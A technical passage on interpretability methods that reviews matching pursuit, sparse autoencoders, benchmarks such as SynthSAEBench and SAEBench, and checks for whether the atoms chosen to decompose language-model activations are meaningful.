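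The logit lens, a popular way to read intermediate activations, takes the inner product of one activation with every token's direction and lists the tokens that score highest. Basile and colleagues point out that this amounts to a single step of MP. The match is exact only if all the directions have the same length and the best score is positive. The methods differ after the first token, because the logit lens never subtracts what that token has explained. In their tests, its lists were noisier and highly redundant. Simultaneous OMP described one head of the language model Mistral-7B with the tokens "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February", and another with "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English".

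To find the heads for a concept, they keep only the tokens related to it, typically run 50 steps, and rank the heads by the share of variance explained. They then test the top heads by reversing the sign of their outputs. For country names in Mistral-7B, reversing eight heads, or 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced accuracy on quiz questions whose answer was a country. Accuracy on other questions fell more slowly, and reversing random heads had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen with the logit lens reduced accuracy equally on both kinds of question.

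For offensive language, the advantage over the logit lens was less consistent. Reversing 32 heads cut the number of toxic responses to 49% of the original on one set of prompts and 66% on another, compared with 68% and 71% for the logit lens. With eight heads, the logit lens was slightly better on the first set.

In the vision-language model LLaVA, reversing the outputs of 16 heads removed almost all colour words from image captions, while caption quality stayed above 80% of its original score. Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five raised the number of colour words by more than 60%. These interventions are better evidence than the token lists, because they show that the heads affect what the model writes.

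### What a fixed vocabulary leaves out

Token names, concept names and SAE labels make a decomposition easy to read, but they also restrict the description of every vector to the same vocabulary. A pursuit returns as many atoms as the user requests, even if none of them fits. If the user requests five words for a head that tracks a token's position in the sentence, the pursuit still returns five words. Basile and colleagues warn that an incomplete or noisy word list can similarly bias the choice of heads. Orthogonal semantic projection can't remove a distractor that nobody listed, and Driver-OMP can't select an intervention that isn't among the candidates.

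Any list of atoms should therefore come with the share of energy it explains, ideally next to the share that random atoms would explain. *Line of Sight* (2025) tests whether an SAE's dictionary contains a concept by approximating the concept's vector with as few atoms as possible, using gradient descent instead of a pursuit. It treats a low L0 as a sign that the dictionary contains the concept. By the earlier estimate for noise, a random direction in 2,304 dimensions would need roughly 200 atoms for a 90% fit, so a good fit with ten is unlikely to happen by chance.

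If the vocabulary doesn't fit, a new one can be learned. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains an SAE on steering vectors instead of activations, without a decoder bias, so each reconstruction is only a weighted sum of atoms. Steering vectors are then no longer unusual inputs for the encoder. But the new atoms have no labels, and because their coefficients are non-negative, opposite directions need separate atoms.

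## How to check that the chosen atoms are meaningful

A pursuit can reconstruct an activation well from atoms that have nothing to do with how the network works. Some atoms may not correspond to any feature in the activation and may be chosen only because they happen to overlap with it. Others may correspond to features that are present but that later layers never use. Low reconstruction error doesn't rule out either problem, so checking a decomposition requires other tests.

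### The objection to strong solvers

Bricken and colleagues worried that iterative solvers might be too strong and recover features the network doesn't use. The next layer mostly multiplies the activation by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinearity, so it can't respond to a feature that only a long search can recover. Knowing that such a feature is present doesn't help to explain the network's behaviour. They also reported that standard dictionary-learning methods had significant problems with overfitting.

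The risk is smaller when the dictionary comes from an ordinary SAE, because a one-pass encoder could detect every atom except the dead ones on at least some inputs. Running pursuit with this dictionary changes which atoms are active on a given token, but it can't add a new kind of feature. MP-SAEs and ITDA lack this protection because they use pursuit to build the dictionary.

The objection also assumes that networks read their features linearly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate how many dimensions that would require. With a million features, 100 of them active at once, a linear decoder needs about 20,000 dimensions and a nonlinear one about 920. A typical model has around 4,096. The estimates set unknown constants to 1, so they give only orders of magnitude. But if a network did store features this densely, a one-pass encoder would miss many of them, and a stronger solver would be more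 suitable.

If transformers decode iteratively, as Vompa suggests they can, they have to spread the iterations over their layers, and a few dozen layers are too few to select 85 atoms one at a time. A short iteration that updates all the coefficients at once is more plausible. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* uses an encoder of this kind with five steps, and its results hardly change with three to ten steps. Such an encoder might be a better model of what a network can decode than a single pass or a full pursuit.

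### Probing and feature absorption on Gemma 2 2B

The MP-SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with the same L0, but their atoms did worse in two tests. The first was sparse probing, in which a classifier uses only k atoms to detect a concept. On more than 100 datasets, every MP-SAE scored notably lower than the other SAEs at both k = 1 and k = 16.

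The second test measured feature absorption. Suppose a network represents "animal" as f₁ = (1, 0) and "dog" as f₂ = (0, 1). A text about a dog then gives the activation (1, 1), and a text about any other animal gives (1, 0). A dictionary with the atoms f₁ and f₂ needs both of them for each dog. Now replace f₂ with this atom:

d = (0.707, 0.707)

The decomposition of the dog text becomes 1.414d, which uses one atom and still has no error. But the "animal" atom is no longer chosen for any text about dogs, so anyone who uses it to find texts about animals will miss the ones about dogs.

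MP makes this saving more easily than a one-pass encoder. If a one-pass encoder uses the atoms as its rows, f₁ still scores 1 on the dog text. To silence f₁, the encoder has to learn a different row, such as (1, −1), which gives wrong scores whenever another feature overlaps with f₂. MP needs no special row because it picks d first, since d scores 1.414 and f₁ only 1, and f₁ scores 0 after the subtraction. The argument that MP separates general concepts from specific ones assumes that it picks the general one first, which it doesn't do here.

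The results on Gemma fit this account. The MP-SAEs had much more absorption than the other types, and the Matryoshka SAEs had the least. The results on the synthetic tree of 20 concepts had suggested the opposite. One likely reason is that MP could continue on the synthetic data until the residual was almost zero, so using one fewer atom had little benefit. On Gemma, it stopped with a substantial residual. The comparison used only one trained SAE per setting, so it is better evidence for the large differences than for the exact ranking.

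### SynthSAEBench

Nobody knows Gemma's true features, so sparse probing and absorption tests are indirect. *SynthSAEBench* uses artificial activations instead, built from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. It tries to make them realistic:

- The most common features are active on up to 40% of activations and the rarest on about 0.05%.
- Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together.
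- Features have weak random correlations, and each direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.
- An activation contains 34 features on average.

The SAEs had only 4,096 atoms, because real models probably have more features than any SAE has atoms. The benchmark trained five types on 200 million activations each, at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per setting. It scored them in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs atoms with true directions one to one and averages the absolute cosines of the pairs. The F1 score treats each atom as a detector for the feature closest to it:

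F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the atom's activations on which the feature is present, and R is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the atom is active.

MP-SAEs had the best explained variance but scored poorly on both MCC and F1. Matryoshka SAEs had poor explained variance but the best MCC and F1 scores, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. This pattern broadly held as the benchmark varied the correlations, feature frequencies and tree depth. One clear advantage of MP-SAEs was that they had no dead atoms.

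The proposed explanation is that MP exploits the overlaps between features, much as it picked the distractor c over the true atoms a and b. This would account for the rise in explained variance when the same features were packed into fewer dimensions. By a rough calculation, the best of 4,096 random atoms removes about 5% of the energy of a random residual in 256 dimensions, the smallest size tested, but only 0.9% in 1,536 dimensions, the largest. At the L0 of 25 used in that test, such picks alone would remove about 70% of the energy in the smaller space and 20% in the larger.

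The benchmark is limited evidence about pursuit in general, for two reasons. First, its printed formula for MP ignores negative scores, so some of the false activations may come from overshoots that MP couldn't correct. Second, logistic regression on the activations detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974. A linear method can read these features almost perfectly, so the benchmark hardly tests the case where a stronger solver should help.

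Other iterative methods have done better. Vafaii and colleagues built BeFOND, which has no encoder. It gives each atom a probability of being active and adjusts all the probabilities together over several rounds. An atom that looked likely earlier can therefore be ruled out when other atoms account for the same part of the activation, which is called explaining away. On SynthSAEBench, BeFOND recovered the true directions better than one-pass SAEs, and its lead grew as the features overlapped more.

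Probing with a single BeFOND atom was 78.9% accurate on Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of 524,288 atoms. The best one-pass SAE trained on the same amount of data reached 77.4%. A simpler iterative method with a different rule for learning the dictionary reached 75.1%, so iteration alone doesn't explain BeFOND's result.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues similarly learned a dictionary for Gemma using FISTA. Classifiers trained on its codes beat those trained on a TopK SAE's codes on all eight datasets, with an average accuracy of 95.8% against 94.6%. Classifiers trained directly on the activations averaged 95.6%. The poor results of MP-SAEs therefore don't justify rejecting every strong solver, though they do give reason not to trust a solver just because its reconstruction error is low.

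### How reliable the measures are

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the measures in SAEBench. One test scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The table shows how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one atom | 0.763 | 0.004 |
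| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one atom | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, top 10 atoms | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, top 50 atoms | 0.094 | 0.083 |

RAVEL tests whether changing some atoms can alter one fact about an entity and leave its other facts alone. Spurious correlation removal deletes atoms to remove a bias from a classifier. Targeted probe perturbation deletes atoms to damage one classifier without damaging related ones.

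A measure can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also scored 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, including MP-SAEs, and compared the scores with the SAEs' true quality. For concepts that combined several features, the rank correlation between sparse probing and MCC was 0.55 with one atom and 0.82 with 16. Spurious correlation removal scored a perfect dictionary with perfect codes below 11 of the trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation was unrelated to MCC at its standard setting. With 500 atoms, both of these measures got worse as SAEs trained longer, and Chanin recommends against using them.

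The negative probing results for MP-SAEs on Gemma are fairly strong evidence because they come from the larger probing suite, the most reliable measure in this audit. BeFOND's lead of 1.5 percentage points is also well above that suite's noise. The absorption results are less certain because the audit didn't cover the absorption measure. Sparse probing may also fail to give a lower score to an atom that is weakly active on many irrelevant inputs, because the classifier sets its own threshold for each atom.

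A plausible label is weak evidence that an atom is meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of SAEs at random values and found that these SAEs performed about as well as fully trained ones on four kinds of evaluation. Even with a frozen encoder, roughly 30% of the latents had automated interpretability scores above 0.7. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomised the language model instead, and SAEs trained on it could still produce latents with scores similar to those from the original model. Text has a lot of structure before any model processes it, so an atom can respond consistently to one kind of text without matching anything the model has learned.

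### Comparing atoms with human labels

If people have labelled the inputs, we can compare the atoms with those labels directly. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for images with a variant of matching pursuit. Here the vector to decompose is a list of ones and zeros that records which images have an attribute, such as a striped belly. For each atom, a similar list records the images on which its coefficient is positive. The algorithm, fully-binary matching pursuit, looks for a few atoms that together reproduce the attribute's list:

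1. Start with all the images that have the attribute as the residual.
2. Pick the atom whose active images best match the residual, using an F-score.
3. Add that atom's images to the approximation and remove them from the residual.
4. Stop and discard the new atom if it doesn't raise the F1 score of the approximation. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a maximum number of atoms.

Suppose images 1 to 5 show the attribute, and three atoms are active on these images:

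| Atom | Active on images | F1 by itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 0.67 |
| C | 4, 5, 7 | 0.50 |

Taking the two best atoms, A and B, lowers the F1 score to 0.67, because B adds only a wrong image. Binary matching pursuit picks A, which leaves images 4 and 5 in the residual, and then picks C, which raises the F1 score to 0.91. The method helps when an SAE has split one human concept over several atoms. Klotz and colleagues recommend using up to three atoms and a version of the F-score that gives more weight to precision, because each atom has to cover only part of the concept.

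A larger dictionary is more likely to contain an atom that matches a label by chance, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They also use an image editor to make pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, and test the matches on these pairs. The matched atoms should become active when the edit adds the attribute and inactive when it removes it. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on this test. For TopK SAEs trained on bird images, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but did much worse on the edited pairs. Some of those matches were therefore probably correlations. For example, an atom matched to stripes might respond to a background where striped birds often appear.

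The experiments didn't include MP-SAEs, but the method needs only a list of active atoms, so it works with codes from any pursuit. Negative coefficients count as inactive, so with signed codes it makes sense to treat the positive and negative uses of an atom as two separate atoms. The main limitation is that the method can find only concepts that somebody has labelled.

### Checks to run on a decomposition

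#### A random dictionary

The easiest check is to run the same pursuit on a random dictionary of the same size, as Google DeepMind did. With 32,768 random atoms, 40 picks should explain about a quarter of any activation's energy in 2,304 dimensions and about 60% in 768. An explained variance of 65% would therefore be well above the baseline in 2,304 dimensions but only slightly above it in 768. Randomly rotating the trained dictionary gives another useful baseline, because it preserves all the overlaps between atoms but destroys their relation to the activations.

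The trained dictionary fails the check if it explains little more than the random one, or if only the first few atoms it contributes do better than random ones. Running the same labelling procedure on the random atoms tests the labels too. If the random atoms' labels are equally convincing, the trained atoms' labels are weak evidence about the network.

#### Agreement with the encoder

If the dictionary comes from an SAE, we can use the Jaccard index to compare the pursuit's support with the encoder's. Some atoms are active on most tokens, so the baseline should be the overlap between the pursuit's support for one token and the encoder's support for an unrelated one.

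The pursuit and the encoder will probably disagree on some atoms, since Google DeepMind found that they typically chose different ones. A disagreement may mean that the pursuit has corrected the encoder's mistake or picked a near-duplicate atom. Disagreement about atoms with large coefficients is a warning sign, because their labels may not fit the inputs on which the pursuit uses them. Reading a sample of those inputs is the best way to find out. MP-SAEs and ITDA have no separate encoder, but the pursuit can be compared with a second solver such as FISTA instead.

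#### Small changes to the input and to k

Adding a little random noise to the activation and rerunning the pursuit shows which picks are fragile. The noise should be shorter than the residual, which the decomposition already treats as error. Picks between near-duplicate atoms are especially fragile. If an activation consists of one atom, and another atom has a cosine of 0.97 with it, swapping them takes only about a sixth as much noise as swapping in a perpendicular atom. Changes among the last few picks are normal. If an early pick changes and most of the later ones change with it, the atoms in the code shouldn't be interpreted individually.

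Rewording a text without changing its meaning is a more realistic test. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined latents that SAEs lose on semantically consistent inputs. For SAEs on Gemma models, many of the lost latents that had been active earlier in the computation still had weak rather than negative scores, while for Mistral-7B almost all had negative scores. A weak score suggests the atom narrowly missed the cut-off, and a negative one suggests its direction is no longer present, so recording the scores of lost atoms helps to distinguish the two cases.

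OMP never drops an earlier pick as k grows, so an atom remaining selected at larger k is no evidence that it was the right pick. Its coefficient is more informative. If the coefficient falls towards zero or changes sign as OMP adds more atoms, the atom was probably approximating a combination of other atoms, as the distractor c did.

#### Loss with the reconstruction in place

The loss recovered shows whether the decomposition keeps what later layers use. It is best measured at several values of k and compared with the loss recovered by the encoder and by the random dictionary at the same L0. A decomposition fails this check if its reconstruction error keeps falling as k grows while the loss stays flat, because the extra atoms then describe parts of the activation that hardly affect the output.

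A good result here supports the decomposition as a whole but not its individual atoms. In the example with f₁ and d, the reconstruction was perfect even though the "animal" atom was inactive on dogs. Absorption therefore has to be checked separately, by collecting inputs that clearly contain the general concept and looking for groups of them on which that concept's atom is inactive. If the same atom for a more specific concept is active throughout such a group, it has probably absorbed the general one.

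#### Removing single atoms

The most direct answer to the objection about strong solvers is to remove one atom and see what the model does. If atom aⱼ has coefficient zⱼ, the model runs with this activation:

x − zⱼaⱼ

Subtracting an atom's contribution from the original activation keeps the residual, so the reconstruction error doesn't affect the result. The controls are to subtract a random direction of the same length, and then another active atom with a similar coefficient. Bricken and colleagues ask that an atom's effect on later layers be consistent with the inputs that activate it. For example, removing an atom for French text should make French words less likely and change little else.

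If removing the atom has no more effect than the controls, the model may not use that direction, even if the label fits the inputs well. Shi and colleagues also distinguish between describing a feature well in words and showing that the network uses it. Near-duplicates of the atom may carry the same information, so they are worth removing at the same time.

If removing an atom has a large effect that doesn't fit its label, the atom probably mixes several features or has the wrong label. Even an effect that fits doesn't prove the label is right, because subtracting the atom also changes the activation's projection onto every direction that overlaps with it. Removing other atoms that overlap strongly with the first but have different labels can help show whether the effect is specific to the chosen atom. If removing them has the same effect, the evidence doesn't favour the chosen atom over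 its neighbours.
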